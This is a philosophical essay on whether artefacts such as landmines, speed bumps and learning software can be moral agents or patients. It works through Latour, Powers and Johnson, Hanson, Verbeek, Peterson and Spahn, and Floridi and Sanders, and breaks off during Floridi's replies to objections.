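# Whether Artefacts Have Moral Status Because They Cause Good or Harm or Are Morally Judged

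## What is claimed about artefacts, and the terms of the dispute

Ethicists and philosophers of technology debate whether artefacts, the things people make, from knives and speed bumps to computer programs, belong in the moral domain in their own right. They ask whether artefacts can act rightly or wrongly, and whether anyone can wrong them. Traditional ethics excludes artefacts from the moral domain. In recent decades some philosophers have argued for including at least some of them, usually on the grounds that artefacts cause so much good and harm, or that people judge, blame and cherish them.

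A soldier buries a landmine during a war, and years later a child treads on it and loses a leg. Such cases are common. In its annual count, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines found that mines and unexploded ordnance killed or wounded 6,929 people in 2025 (*Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). About 84 per cent were civilians, and children made up half of the civilians whose age was recorded (*Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says*, Arab News, 2026). Improvised mines that go off when someone puts weight on them or disturbs a tripwire were the deadliest type. Syria's toll rose by more than half in a year, largely because people were going home after the fighting.

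Nobody decides to hurt anybody at the moment of such an explosion, and the soldier may be far away or dead. Much about the event is still morally clear: people made and laid the mine, someone may have failed to clear it, and a child has been terribly injured. It is unclear whether the mine itself is a moral matter, over and above these people and what they did. Everyday language can suggest that it is, but the same language is used where nobody is assigning blame. The ICRC's news release *These weapons belong in the past* (2026) describes how landmines "claim lives, shatter families and devastate communities", and people also say that floods claim lives without blaming the water.

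### The terms

An *artefact* is a thing that people make for a purpose. A speed bump is an artefact, but a pothole formed by wear is not, even though both slow cars. Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman, in a chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014), define artefacts as human-made material objects. The term here also covers computer programs, since much of the debate is about them. Johnson and Noorman also warn that where an artefact begins and ends is partly a matter of convention. Johnson's refrigerator keeps food cold only while a power company's employees do their jobs and she pays the bill, so talk of what "the refrigerator" does singles out one component of a much larger arrangement. Likewise, a land mine harms nobody until one person has laid it and another has stepped on it.

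On the standard conception, a *moral agent* is a being that can act on moral reasons, is expected to do so, and is accountable for its actions. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, concludes that only adult, rational human beings clearly meet these conditions.

A *moral patient* is a being that others can wrong and therefore owe duties to. A baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent. *The Moral Status of Animals*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the class of beings that can recognise moral claims differs from the class that can suffer moral wrongs.

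A duty *to* a thing differs from a duty *about* it, though the two are easy to confuse. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, compares a person with a painting. There may be a duty not to damage either, but the distinction depends on whose sake the duty is for. Someone who slashes a portrait may wrong its owner, or the public who came to see it, without wronging the canvas. *Moral Status*, a Cambridge University Press chapter, explains the difference by interests, because things can go well or badly for a person, while paintings and cars have no interests to promote or set back. This is a substantive theory that not everyone need accept. People have also asked about the moral status of mountains and ecosystems, so the definition of a moral patient does not by itself exclude artefacts.

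In his chapter of the Kroes and Verbeek volume, Luciano Floridi writes *A* for the class of everything that can in principle be a source of moral action and *P* for the class of everything that can in principle receive it. He counts five possible relations between the two classes and finds that most ethical theories adopt one of two. Either *A* = *P*, so that agents and patients are the same beings, or *A* is a proper subset of *P*, so that every agent is a patient but some patients, such as animals, are not agents. Anyone who holds either view and accepts an artefact as an agent must therefore also accept it as a patient. On either view, a philosopher who wanted to say only that the mine did wrong would also have to say that people can wrong the mine. To avoid this, the philosopher would have to accept agents that nobody can wrong. Floridi's example of such an agent is something like Aristotle's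 God, which affects the world but can never be affected by it.

*Moral relevance* is much weaker than any of this. Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers, also in the Kroes and Verbeek volume, count a thing as morally relevant if it substantially affects the moral evaluation of a situation or what the agents in it ought to do. In *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, Peterson and Spahn (2010) describe a terrorist who presses a button on a suitcase. If the suitcase holds an atomic bomb, ten million people die; if it is empty, nothing happens. The terrorist's intention and finger movement are the same in both cases, yet the presence of the bomb can change the verdict on the act, even if the bomb is not an agent. Peterson and Spahn also observe that flowers and volcanoes sometimes alter what people are able to do, so a thing can easily have relevance of some kind.

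Finally, *moral status* means counting in one's own right as a moral agent, a moral patient or both. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines the term a little more narrowly, so that a thing has moral status if and only if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. That definition covers patients, but the debate about artefacts has mostly been about agents, so the term needs to include both here.

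Many authors use "moral status" far more loosely. Kroes and Verbeek introduce the moral status of technology as the question of whether technology, *or its influence on human life*, may be good or bad, and they use "moral status" and "moral significance" more or less interchangeably. Peterson and Spahn discuss the moral status of individual actions, which are neither agents nor patients. So "artefacts have moral status" could mean anything from "design raises ethical questions", which hardly anyone would deny, to "a gun can be guilty". Kroes and Verbeek allow that their contributors may disagree partly because they have different ideas of what is at stake.

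### The traditional view

Most of the debate starts from a position that Kroes and Verbeek describe but do not endorse, which is that only agents and their acts can be morally assessed. On this view, people can condemn making a mine, selling it or deciding to bury it beside a village path, but they cannot morally judge the mine itself. Calling a speed bump morally good or a gun morally bad is therefore a *category mistake*, because it uses a description that cannot apply to things of that kind. Peterson and Spahn give a wall and a prime number as examples of things that cannot be morally good.

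On the traditional view, even the familiar claim that guns are morally *neutral* is confused, because it places guns at zero on a moral scale where they don't belong at all.

People can still praise and criticise artefacts in the ordinary way. Calling a mine that fails to explode a poor mine is a judgement about how well it works. On the traditional view, "that is an evil weapon" can be read as "people do evil in making or using it". Whether this reading loses something is part of a separate dispute about the neutrality of artefacts.

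The category-mistake charge presupposes the traditional view and gives no independent reason to believe it. Judging artefacts would be no mistake if they were agents of some sort or carried values in their design, and Kroes and Verbeek identify these as the ways philosophers have tried to bring artefacts into morality. Even if the traditional view is right about moral assessment, the charge doesn't settle whether artefacts are moral patients, meaning things people can wrong. A newborn baby has done nothing that anyone could assess and is neither morally good nor bad, yet people can wrong it.

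### Why philosophers of technology raised the question

People have long worried about what tools do to their users. Kroes and Verbeek retell a Chinese story about a man who waters his garden by climbing into a well and carrying the water out in his arms. A traveller recommends a lever that would fill a hundred ditches a day. The gardener knows of the device but is ashamed to use it, because he has heard that whoever works with machines develops a machine heart. He worries that using the machine will change him, whatever he uses it for.

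On the common-sense view, as Oxford University Press's *The Ethics of Artifacts* presents it, an artefact is a neutral means and the user supplies the end. Philosophers of technology came to think that this view missed how artefacts shape conduct. Brey distinguishes two effects. Artefacts steer behaviour, as when a car flashes a warning at people who have not fastened their seat belts. They also change outcomes without steering anybody. For example, a computer network that gives extra bandwidth to some users at random is less just than one that serves all users equally, though it makes nobody behave better or worse. Peter-Paul Verbeek, in his chapter of the collection, mentions navigation systems that help drivers keep to the speed limit and prenatal tests that inform decisions about abortion. He reasons that if ethics is about how to act, and technologies help to shape how people act, then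 there is good reason to grant technologies moral significance.

So far, this is an argument that artefacts are morally relevant. Some philosophers went further, and Kroes and Verbeek say this shifted the debate from whether technology's influence on human life is good or bad to whether artefacts are, in some literal sense, good or bad agents.

Their collection covers most of the current positions. Allan Hanson holds that the agent of an action is the whole combination of people and things needed to perform it, and that moral responsibility is spread across all of them. Verbeek also treats moral agency as a joint product of humans and technologies. He says he is often asked, "So you really think we should blame cars for traffic accidents?" He replies that he does not consider technologies moral agents by themselves, and that scholars who think they are agents just as humans are would be hard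 to find. Floridi argues that some software can be a source of good and evil even though it has no mind and bears no responsibility. Joseph Pitt denies that artefacts contain values at all. Ibo van de Poel and Kroes take an intermediate position, arguing that artefacts can embody values, as does Brey, who grants them moral roles but not agency.

Moral patients get much less attention, and the editors' introduction frames the dispute almost entirely as one about agency. The dispute has continued since then. In *A Pragmatic Approach to Settling the Debate on the Moral Agency of Technology*, Mesfin finds that some scholars class artefacts as mere means while others grant them moral agency.

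### Four inferences and the premise they lack

Arguments for the moral status of artefacts begin either with the good or harm an artefact causes or with people's moral responses to it. People may evaluate it morally or hold moral attitudes towards it, such as blame, gratitude or reverence.

Artefacts often cause good or harm, and people often judge them morally. Carl Mitcham, in the Kroes and Verbeek volume, imagines a prehistoric toolmaker who cuts himself on his own blade and complains that it has an evil spirit. Illies and Meijers cite a study by Friedman and Millett in which 83 per cent of computer science students attributed some aspect of agency, such as decision-making or intention, to computers, and 21 per cent implied that computers bear moral responsibility for errors. This is evidence about how the students thought and talked, but it doesn't settle whether they were right.

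From either starting point one might conclude that the artefact is an agent or that it is a patient, which makes four inferences.

| Fact about the artefact | Status inferred | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It causes good or harm | Moral agent | A speed bump protects children by slowing cars, so the speed bump is a moral agent. |
| It causes good or harm | Moral patient | A ventilator keeps a woman alive, so she owes the ventilator good treatment. |
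| People judge it or hold moral attitudes towards it | Moral agent | Students blame a computer for an error, so the computer answers for the error. |
| People judge it or hold moral attitudes towards it | Moral patient | A family reveres an old violin, so whoever smashes it wrongs the violin. |

None of these is valid as it stands. Each moves from a fact about effects or attitudes to a claim about what a thing answers for or what people owe it, and something has to connect the two. For the speed bump the full argument would run:

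1. The speed bump causes good.
2. Whatever causes good or harm is a moral agent.
3. So the speed bump is a moral agent.

The conclusion now follows, so the argument depends on line 2. As written, that line is far too broad, because it makes lightning and volcanoes moral agents. A defender can narrow it, for instance to things that somebody designed to have the effect in question, or can change what "moral agent" means. Brey finds that most people who call artefacts moral agents offer a new conception to replace the old one, and defend it as useful rather than as a truer account of what artefacts are. The speed bump may well be an agent in the new sense, but that leaves open whether it has any responsibility.

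The argument that a ventilator has moral status because it benefits patients requires a principle such as "whatever benefits a person deserves something in return". This principle is plausible when applied to a benefactor who meant well, but odd when applied to a machine.

The argument about the computer needs the further premise that whatever people blame is blameworthy. But people often blame the wrong party, and their habits of blaming technology look self-serving. Kroes and Verbeek notice that in stories, humans tend to get the praise for using technology wisely when it does good, while the technology gets the blame when it does harm, as in the story of the Golem, a human creation that takes on a life of its own. If blame shifts in this way, a defender of the argument has to explain which instances of blame are evidence of agency, and why.

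Even if smashing the violin would be very bad, it doesn't follow that anybody owes the violin something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against inferring a thing's moral status from how wrong it is to act on it in some way. It may be worse for a parent to kill his own child than a stranger's, but the two children have the same moral status; the difference lies in the parent's special relationship to his own child. Smashing the violin could likewise be a serious wrong entirely because of the family.

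The dispute is mostly about these linking premises, since few people doubt that landmines maim children or that people hate landmines for it. Refuting a linking premise removes one argument for moral status but does not prove that the artefact has none. A machine that had interests, or that could weigh moral reasons, would have a claim to moral status on those grounds, whatever it caused and however people felt about it.

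## Why some philosophers call ordinary artefacts moral agents

Philosophers who want to call a speed bump a moral agent need a reason besides its effect on traffic, because a fallen tree slows cars just as well and nobody calls the tree a moral agent. Bruno Latour points to the work that artefacts take over from people, Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson to the purpose that designers build into them, and Hanson and Verbeek to the way people and artefacts act together. All of them write about ordinary things, such as knives, cars and bridges, whereas Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argue mainly about software.

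Brey distinguishes two effects of artefacts, steering people's conduct and altering outcomes, and most of the case for agency depends on the first. When a seat-belt warning gets a driver to buckle up, the warning might have a share in a human act. With the unequal computer network, there is no such act to share in, only an unfair result that people can trace back to whoever built or runs the network.

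### Handing a rule over to a thing

In *Where are the missing masses?*, Latour (1992) describes getting into his car in a bad mood and deciding to drive without a seat belt. A red light flashes and an alarm sounds, and he holds out for twenty seconds before buckling up. He wonders whether the morality lies in him or in the car. Later in Latour's story, engineers link the ignition to a sensor in the belt, and he has his garage disconnect it. The engineers then introduce a belt that straps the driver in as the door closes, which makes it almost impossible to drive unbelted. Latour calls the rule "IF a car is moving, THEN the driver has a seat belt" a *program of action*, a course of conduct that people can assign to other people, to things or to a mixture of both.

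Latour's essay "Where Are the Missing Masses?" compares a problem in sociology to one in physics. Some physicists cannot find enough mass in the universe to fit their theories, and Latour thinks sociologists have similar trouble explaining good behaviour, because social ties and moral laws seem too weak to account for all of it. He thinks artefacts account for the rest. To work out what an artefact contributes, he imagines what people would have to do without it. Without hinges, anyone entering a building would have to knock a hole in the wall and then rebuild it. Without a mechanical door-closer, somebody would have to pay a porter to shut the door, and the porter might fall asleep. Latour calls this transfer of work *delegation*, and he thinks people can delegate duties and values as well as physical effort.

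Latour applies the idea to roads. On a motorway he once slowed down for a man in a yellow suit who was waving a red flag, and saw as he passed that the man was a machine. The road engineers could instead have used a flag alone, a sign or a speed bump, which the French call a "laid policeman". Brey develops the example by comparing a police officer, a street sign and a speed bump that all enforce the same limit of thirty miles an hour. The officer enforces a moral rule by making drivers slow down in a crowded neighbourhood, and so does the bump. If enforcing the rule is what makes the officer a moral agent here, it seems arbitrary not to call the bump one too.

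The weak step in the argument is inferring that two things have the same moral standing because they do the same work. Latour's thought experiment measures how much effort a thing saves, but two things can save the same effort in ways that differ morally. A police officer can wave an ambulance through, or listen to a driver who thinks the limit is too low. Brey makes a similar point, that people can argue with an officer, or try to persuade or threaten one, but can only build, redesign or remove a speed bump. Latour writes that "no human is as relentlessly moral as a machine", but that relentlessness is the problem, because the bump jolts the ambulance too. It makes drivers follow a rule without anybody at the scene weighing the reasons for it.

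Latour's criterion also has odd limits. As Brey states it, an artefact is a moral agent when it carries a program of action that enforces a moral rule. A landmine would not qualify because it enforces no moral rule, even though it does far more harm than a speed bump does good. Latour's door-closer raises the same problem. It stores energy from each person who pushes the door, and his grandmother and small nephews were too weak to push it. The mechanism shut them out, possibly without anyone intending it, yet "keep the door closed" is hardly a moral rule. A defender could widen the criterion to cover any program with morally important results, but it would then no longer require enforcing a moral rule, the feature that made the comparison with the officer persuasive.

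Latour might answer that all this assumes a view he rejects. He helped to develop *actor-network theory*, which explains events by networks of people and things and describes both in the same terms. According to the editors' introduction to a reprint of Latour's essay, the approach does not take machines to think like people or decide how to act. In the seat-belt story, the driver doesn't act alone either, because he, the car, the engineers and the police together make him behave. On this view, calling one of them "the agent" is a choice about which part of the network to focus on.

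Delegation may be a good way to explain why drivers slow down, and it gives a sociologist grounds for including the speed bump in that explanation. Saying who has done right or wrong is a further step, and counting the speed bump among those responsible for what happens would take another argument. Barbetta, in *Is My Car Evil?*, quotes the sociologist John Law, who also works in this tradition, as saying that the lack of any fundamental difference between people and objects is "an analytical stance, not an ethical position". Barbetta agrees, for the reason usually credited to Hume, that a claim about how things are does not by itself establish how anyone should act.

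### Purpose built into the thing

In a 2004 paper that Brey describes, Powers and Johnson define agency as requiring causal efficacy and *intentionality*, but not a mind. In philosophy, intentionality means being directed at something, as a fear of dogs is directed at dogs. Powers and Johnson argue that artefacts are directed at things too. A telephone, for example, is directed at fingers, ears and human speech. Its directedness comes from its function, which comes from what its designers intended.

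This lets them separate a speed bump, which is there to slow cars, from a pothole that merely happens to slow them. Someone who asks why traffic slowed can therefore be given a reason if the bump slowed it, but only a cause if the pothole did. Powers and Johnson conclude that only the bump is an agent. They call it a *moral* agent because it enforces moral rules and has consequences for moral patients. The people who gave it its directedness, above all the designers, remain responsible for what it does.

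This improves on an argument from effects alone because it excludes fallen trees, lightning and volcanoes. It also includes landmines, which their makers directed at people, if an artefact only has to have consequences for moral patients and doesn't have to enforce a moral rule.

Brey objects that Powers and Johnson have confused an intentional property with an intentional state. Intentional states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, give their owner reasons to act. The speed bump has only what the philosopher John Searle calls derived intentionality, a directedness that it gets from somebody else's intentions. Brey therefore considers it false to say "The car slowed down because the speed bump intended it to." The car slowed down because designers and traffic controllers intend speed bumps to slow cars.

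Suppose a road crew digs a hole to slow traffic, and it happens to be identical to a pothole that wear has made in the next street. On Powers and Johnson's account, the crew's hole is an agent and the pothole is not, although both affect every car in exactly the same way. This does not necessarily refute the account, because many important differences between things lie in their history (a genuine banknote can look just like a good forgery). But the two holes differ only in what the crew did and wanted, which is good evidence that the crew acted but no evidence that the hole did.

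Powers and Johnson say they have "practical reasons" for calling artefacts agents: they want to draw attention to how design shapes the moral character of the world. They leave responsibility with designers, so the speed bump they call an agent is not responsible for anything. It also doesn't deliberate, and nobody expects it to meet a moral standard. It therefore has none of the three features of a moral agent on the standard conception, and someone who accepts everything they say about speed bumps can still deny that speed bumps are moral agents in that sense.

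In a later paper, *Computer systems*, Johnson herself denied that even computers are moral agents. She finds that a computer system's behaviour meets four of the five traditional conditions for moral agency but cannot meet the remaining one. The system has no mental states, and even if someone could describe it as having them, it would have no intendings to act that arise from freedom. She still credits computer systems with intentionality. Hanson quotes her as saying that they cannot be moral agents by themselves but can be "components of moral agency".

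### People and tools as joint doers

Hanson takes the idea of components much further. He starts from a principle that almost everyone accepts, that responsibility for a deed lies with whoever did it. But people do very little without things. A violinist, for example, cannot play without a violin. If a thing is essential to a deed, Hanson reasons, it is part of whatever does the deed, and so it shares the responsibility, moral as well as causal. He calls the combination of person and thing a *composite agency*.

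Hanson borrows an example from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who described a blind man walking with a stick. On this view, what walks is the man, the stick and the street together. When the same man sits down to read Braille, the doer is the man together with the raised marks on the page. Hanson concludes that no doer exists before its deed, so he counts two different doers where other people would see one man doing two things.

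One objection is that moral agents need minds, and violins have none. Hanson replies that having a mind means acting intelligently, an idea he finds in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. If the man and the violin together perform intelligently, then the pair meets the requirement of having a mind. His best case is the computerised system that Eurotransplant uses to allocate donor organs in Europe. A person can presumably override any particular allocation, but the system produces the ordinary decisions, and it is hard to name a human being who made them. Hanson holds the whole system of designers, operators, hardware and software responsible for those decisions.

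The case shows that a decision can lack an obvious human author, but not that the hardware is an author. People chose the allocation rules, approved them and keep the system running, and they can answer for doing so even if none of them picked today's recipient. Hanson also concedes that the doer must include a rational human component for the deed to have any moral significance, which is why he doesn't hold an overflowing toilet responsible for water damage. That concession means that whether there is anything to answer for depends on the human component.

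Hanson's test for what counts as part of the doer also includes too much. If everything essential to a deed is part of what did it, then the victim of a stabbing is part of what did the stabbing, because a stabbing requires a victim. Hanson includes the street in the blind man's walk, so he can't easily exclude the victim for being passive. He would need a principle that includes the knife but excludes the victim. The obvious candidate is that the attacker used the knife for a purpose, but that reintroduces the distinction between a doer and a tool.

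Barbetta draws a similar worry from a real accident. In January 2018 a car on autopilot drove into a fire engine parked on a Californian motorway. Barbetta thinks that if responsibility is spread across the driver, the sensors, the software, the engineers, the parked fire engine and so on, it loses its meaning and nobody seems to bear it. He also reports a partial answer from the political theorist Jane Bennett, who studied the North American blackout of 2003, when many small events together cut off power to tens of millions of people. She accepts that spreading agency so widely makes it harder to blame anyone, but thinks people can still look for the sources of harm. That is a sensible aim for an inquiry into a blackout, but it gives up the kind of responsibility that Hanson set out to share.

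Even if a person and a gun together counted as an agent, that would not make the gun an agent. Brey compares this to salt water, which is liquid although the salt in it doesn't have the properties of a liquid. The comparison shows why Hanson can't infer that all the parts of a whole share responsibility just because the whole is responsible.

### Technologies that shape the choice

Verbeek is more interested in how a tool changes a person's view of the situation than in whether the deed needed the tool. He calls this influence *mediation*, and his main example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy.

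Verbeek argues that an ultrasound scan shapes how parents see the foetus, rather than simply showing it to them. By measuring features that bear on the foetus's health, such as the thickness of the fold at the back of the neck, the scan presents it as a possible patient. Where abortion is available, a congenital disease becomes suffering that the parents could prevent, and expecting a child becomes, in part, choosing one. Even declining the scan is now a decision. Nobody planned these effects. According to Verbeek, the inventors of ultrasound did not develop it for diagnosis, let alone to change how people think about abortion.

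He thinks people and technologies produce the decision together, so moral agency is spread over both. He accepts that a scan forces nobody to do anything, but he denies that the parents reason on their own and use it only as a neutral instrument to get information.

Moral agency is usually thought to require intention and freedom, and Verbeek reinterprets both. He argues that technologies contribute to intention because they direct what people notice and do (the Latin *intendere* means to give direction). He defines freedom as the ability to act and to take up an attitude towards the influences on one's life, not as the absence of outside influence. On this definition, a driver who slows down at a speed bump, or a couple who look at a scan, can still act freely.

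Verbeek's most striking evidence is a case reported in a Dutch journal. Doctors had put an electrode deep in the brain of a man with Parkinson's disease. His symptoms improved markedly, but he lost his inhibitions, spent too much money and had affairs, and he was not really aware that he had changed until the doctors switched the stimulation off. Without it he was bedridden. While the device was off, he chose to enter a psychiatric hospital, where he could switch it on and other people could protect him from himself. Verbeek attributes the man's intentions under stimulation to a hybrid of human and technology.

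The device changed what the man wanted, so it influenced him more deeply than any speed bump influences a driver. But a drug or a tumour can also change what somebody wants, and few people would say that a tumour shared in the patient's actions. The case is stronger evidence for the man's reduced responsibility than for the electrode's share in what he did.

### Peterson and Spahn's objections

Peterson and Spahn tried to turn Verbeek's position into an explicit argument. They took its lines from several of his works, and they admit that he never says how the lines fit together. In paraphrase, they are:

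1. Artefacts actively help to shape people's being in the world.
2. People and technologies no longer have a separate existence.
3. Technologies have intentionality.
4. So moral agency is distributed over people and artefacts.

Peterson and Spahn reject all three premises. Against line 1, they say that technologies affect people only passively, and that the active party is whoever decides to design, make or sell them. This is partly a disagreement over the word "actively". The ultrasound case creates some difficulty for their view, since no designer decided on the effect that interests Verbeek. But the fact that nobody intended an effect does not mean the machine intended it. If Verbeek drops "actively", line 1 becomes a claim that Peterson and Spahn already accept and that is also true of the weather.

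Line 2 is false if taken literally, because a solar-powered satellite would go on existing for decades after the last human died. Peterson and Spahn therefore consider other readings. One is that knowledge of how to run the satellite exists only in human heads. By that standard, people have no separate existence from Saturn either, since what they know about Saturn would be lost too. The most promising reading is that technology changes what counts as a person and what counts as a mere object, as the scan changes how parents regard the foetus. Peterson and Spahn reply that this confuses where a belief comes from with how things are. Many people's moral opinions depend partly on what the Pope says, whether they follow him or react against him, but he and they are still separate.

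This answers line 2 well as a claim about what exists, but it answers the ultrasound case less well, because the scan changes more than what parents believe. It gives them a choice they did not have before and a new responsibility that comes with it. These are as much facts about their situation as the width of the road is a fact about a driver's. Verbeek can keep that point without saying that people and scanners are inseparable. But the new responsibility belongs to the parents and perhaps to their doctors, and the case gives no reason to assign any of it to the scanner.

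Peterson and Spahn find line 3 the least plausible. Verbeek had supported it with an example from the philosopher Don Ihde. A fountain pen is slow, so the writer has time to think a sentence over, while a word processor makes it easy to go back and change single words. Each encourages a certain way of writing, and Verbeek takes this as a sign of intentionality. Peterson and Spahn answer with a man-made path through an Alpine valley. The path also encourages a certain use, since walkers tend to follow it, but nobody would say it has intentions. The example is well chosen because somebody built the path for a purpose, so a defender can't dismiss it as a piece of nature.

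Peterson later made the point with a natural object as well, in *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*, a symposium on Verbeek's book *Moralizing Technology* that Selinger opens. By then Verbeek had distinguished the ability to form intentions from a weaker kind of intentionality, mere directedness towards reality. Peterson is willing to grant artefacts the weaker kind. But he says that if helping to shape new experiences is enough for it, the Matterhorn has it too, because climbing the mountain gives people experiences they could not have otherwise. He replaces "technology" with "mountain" in a passage of Verbeek's about binoculars, thermometers and air conditioners, and finds that it reads just as well.

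The natural reply is that people made the binoculars, unlike the Matterhorn. Peterson accepts this difference but points out that Verbeek's criterion doesn't depend on it. Powers and Johnson's criterion does, so they can exclude the mountain. But Verbeek can't simply adopt their criterion, because it ties an artefact's directedness to its designers' intentions, and he chose ultrasound as an example of influence that goes beyond anyone's intentions.

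### What is left when artefacts are only involved

In his 2014 chapter, Verbeek replies to Peterson and other critics that he only ever claimed artefacts are *involved* in moral agency. He tells Peterson that he never meant that artefacts have intentions, only that they help to shape people's intentions. He adds that looking only at what an artefact's makers had in mind will miss effects such as those of ultrasound. Illies and Meijers had objected that nobody imprisons a murderer's pistol along with the murderer. Verbeek agrees that nobody should, because one can recognise that a pistol shapes what people do without thinking it can be blamed.

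The critics had some basis for their reading. In the passages Peterson quotes from the 2011 book, Verbeek writes that technologies "have" (his quotation marks) the nonhuman part of a distributed intentionality, and that people and technologies share in it equally. The 2014 wording is weaker and easier to defend.

It also drops the conclusion that an artefact is a moral agent in its own right. The remaining claim is that artefacts change which moral questions people face, what they notice when answering them and what they can do about the answer. The ultrasound case and the history of the seat belt support all of this well. Brey and Peterson could accept this claim without calling any artefact an agent.

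Verbeek concedes that things do not have moral agency by themselves, but he makes the more ambitious claim that human beings don't either, because agency exists only in the relations between people and things. If that were right, the concession would do little to weaken his position, since people would lack independent agency too. Brey thinks Verbeek has not shown that agency depends on these relations. A person without any artefacts can still deliberate, form intentions and act, and people remain moral agents whether or not they are using tools. The ultrasound case shows that one technology shaped one kind of decision, but this does not establish that there would be no moral agents without technology.

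Verbeek's practical advice also fits poorly with the idea that people and things have equal standing. He wants designers to anticipate how their products will influence people, and users to learn to recognise that influence, so that both can take responsibility for it. His advice includes no such role for the scanner. Unlike Latour, he insists on distinguishing people from things, though he denies that they are radically separate. But once that distinction includes who can take responsibility, it covers most of what the standard conception of a moral agent was meant to capture.

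Peterson finds the same tension in Verbeek's remarks about shootings. Verbeek locates the agency in the person and the gun together, and says that this does not reduce human responsibility. Peterson can make sense of that only by supposing that there are two agents, the shooter and the shooter-with-gun, who are both responsible for the same shot. He allows that a bank and its chairman can both be responsible, but for different things. Verbeek could avoid positing a second agent by saying that "the agency of the person and the gun" just means the agency of a person whose options and temptations the gun has changed, which fits what he says in 2014.

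The wider use of "moral agent" might still be worth adopting because it is useful, whatever it leaves out. Brey thinks a concept is worth using if it draws attention to something important without hiding something else that matters. He credits the wider use with making people notice how much artefacts contribute to moral life, which ethics had long neglected, but objects that it takes away a word for beings who deliberate and can answer for themselves. Fritz, Brandt and colleagues also oppose the wider use for computer systems in *Moral agency without responsibility?*, and recommend keeping "moral agency" for human beings so that both human responsibility and the effects of machines stay in view. Mesfin looks for a middle way in John Dewey's pragmatism, arguing that both camps draw too sharp a line between means and ends.

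Brey's objection seems stronger, because the benefit doesn't depend on calling artefacts agents. A highway authority that wants fewer children hurt needs to know that drivers slow down for bumps and ignore signs, and that bumps delay ambulances. It can know this, and require its engineers to take it into account, without calling a bump an agent.

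## Floridi and Sanders on software as a moral agent without a mind

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders set a test for moral agency that most ordinary artefacts fail. Floridi thinks it would be absurd to consider the moral accountability of the magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall. He and Sanders are mainly interested in programs. They call their view "mind-less morality", because a program can pass the test without having a mind.

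They set out the argument in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), which has 716 citations in the Scopus database. Floridi restated it at length in *Artificial Agents and Their Moral Nature* (2014), his chapter of the Kroes and Verbeek volume. In outline, it runs:

1. Choose a *level of abstraction*, the set of observable features under which to describe a system.
2. At that level, count the system as an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable.
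3. Call an action *morally qualifiable* if and only if it can cause moral good or evil.
4. Call an agent a moral agent if and only if it is capable of morally qualifiable action.

Some software meets the criteria at a suitable level of abstraction, so some software is a moral agent. Line 2 is supposed to exclude lightning and volcanoes, which also cause good and harm.

### Choosing a level of abstraction

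Floridi introduces levels of abstraction with an overheard conversation. Anne, a collector, says that the thing they are discussing has an anti-theft device, is kept in a garage and has had only one owner. Ben, a hobbyist tinkerer, says that its engine isn't the original and its leather is worn. Carole, an economist, says that its spare parts are expensive. They are probably discussing a car, though it could be a motorcycle or an aeroplane. Each speaker describes it using different *observables*, and a level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. None of the three is mistaken, and a buyer might want to combine Anne's list with Ben's.

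Floridi doubts that "agent" has a definition that works for every purpose, so he thinks people should choose a level of abstraction before they argue about what counts as an agent. He credits Alan Turing with doing this for intelligence. Turing chose typed conversation as the level and asked what a machine would have to do in it to count as intelligent, without defining intelligence itself.

To find the right level for agency, Floridi starts with a human being called Jan. At a very abstract level, Jan is an agent simply because Jan starts changes in the environment. An earthquake does that too. Since earthquakes "can hardly count as agents", Floridi decides that this level leaves out too much, and he adds three criteria:

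- *Interactivity*: the agent and its environment can act on each other.
- *Autonomy*: the agent can change its state without directly responding to an interaction.
- *Adaptability*: the agent's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

Autonomy in this sense requires no reasons or choices. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026) explain in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* that even a pendulum is autonomous, though it is neither interactive nor adaptable.

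Floridi's main illustration is Menace, a system that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes and beads to play noughts and crosses. It has a matchbox for each of the 300 or so positions it can face, and the coloured beads in a box stand for the legal moves. The operator picks a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. If Menace loses, the operator removes one bead for each move it made, so that those moves become less likely. After a draw, the operator puts back two beads for each one played, and after a win, four. After enough games, Menace never loses.

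Whether Menace is an agent depends, for Floridi, on what the observer can see.

| What the observer sees | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One game | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A series of games and their results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The games, the boxes and the written rules for working them | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Menace's play improves over a series of games, so to someone watching, it seems to change the rule it plays by. Someone who can also look into the boxes finds that the rule stayed the same and only the number of beads changed. Floridi treats modern software in the same way. Users of early programs could read the code, but most users today cannot, so he thinks a level of abstraction that hides the code is appropriate for them. At that level, a spam filter that learns its user's preferences is an agent.

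### Two carers on camera

Floridi next imagines watching two entities, H and W, through a security camera. Both record data about a hospital patient, adjust the room's temperature, and revise their procedures according to which treatments have worked. Then H kills the patient and W cures her. Both meet the three criteria and each has caused good or evil, so both are moral agents by Floridi's definition. One is human and the other artificial, but Floridi doesn't say which. He argues that a reader who can't tell them apart should agree that artificial systems can be moral agents.

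This doesn't follow from the camera footage alone. A camera cannot show whether H wanted the patient dead or believed that the drug was safe, and anyone judging a human carer would want to know. Failing to see a difference from one viewpoint is evidence that there is none only if everything relevant is visible from that viewpoint. Floridi reasons the same way about Jan. At the most abstract level nobody can tell Jan from an earthquake, and he concludes that the level is too abstract, not that earthquakes are agents. A critic can likewise argue that because programs can hardly count as moral agents, the camera must be leaving something out.

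Floridi expects this reply and asks what is missing. The question is fair, because a critic who cannot name anything is only insisting that moral agents must be human. Floridi considers four candidates: goals, intentions, freedom and responsibility. His argument depends more on what he says about these than on the story of H and W.

### Goals, intentions and freedom

The *teleological objection* is that artificial agents have no goals. Floridi answers that programs can behave in a goal-directed way, so both H and W would still pass if he added goals to the criteria. He leaves goals out because he wants his account to also cover groups and institutions.

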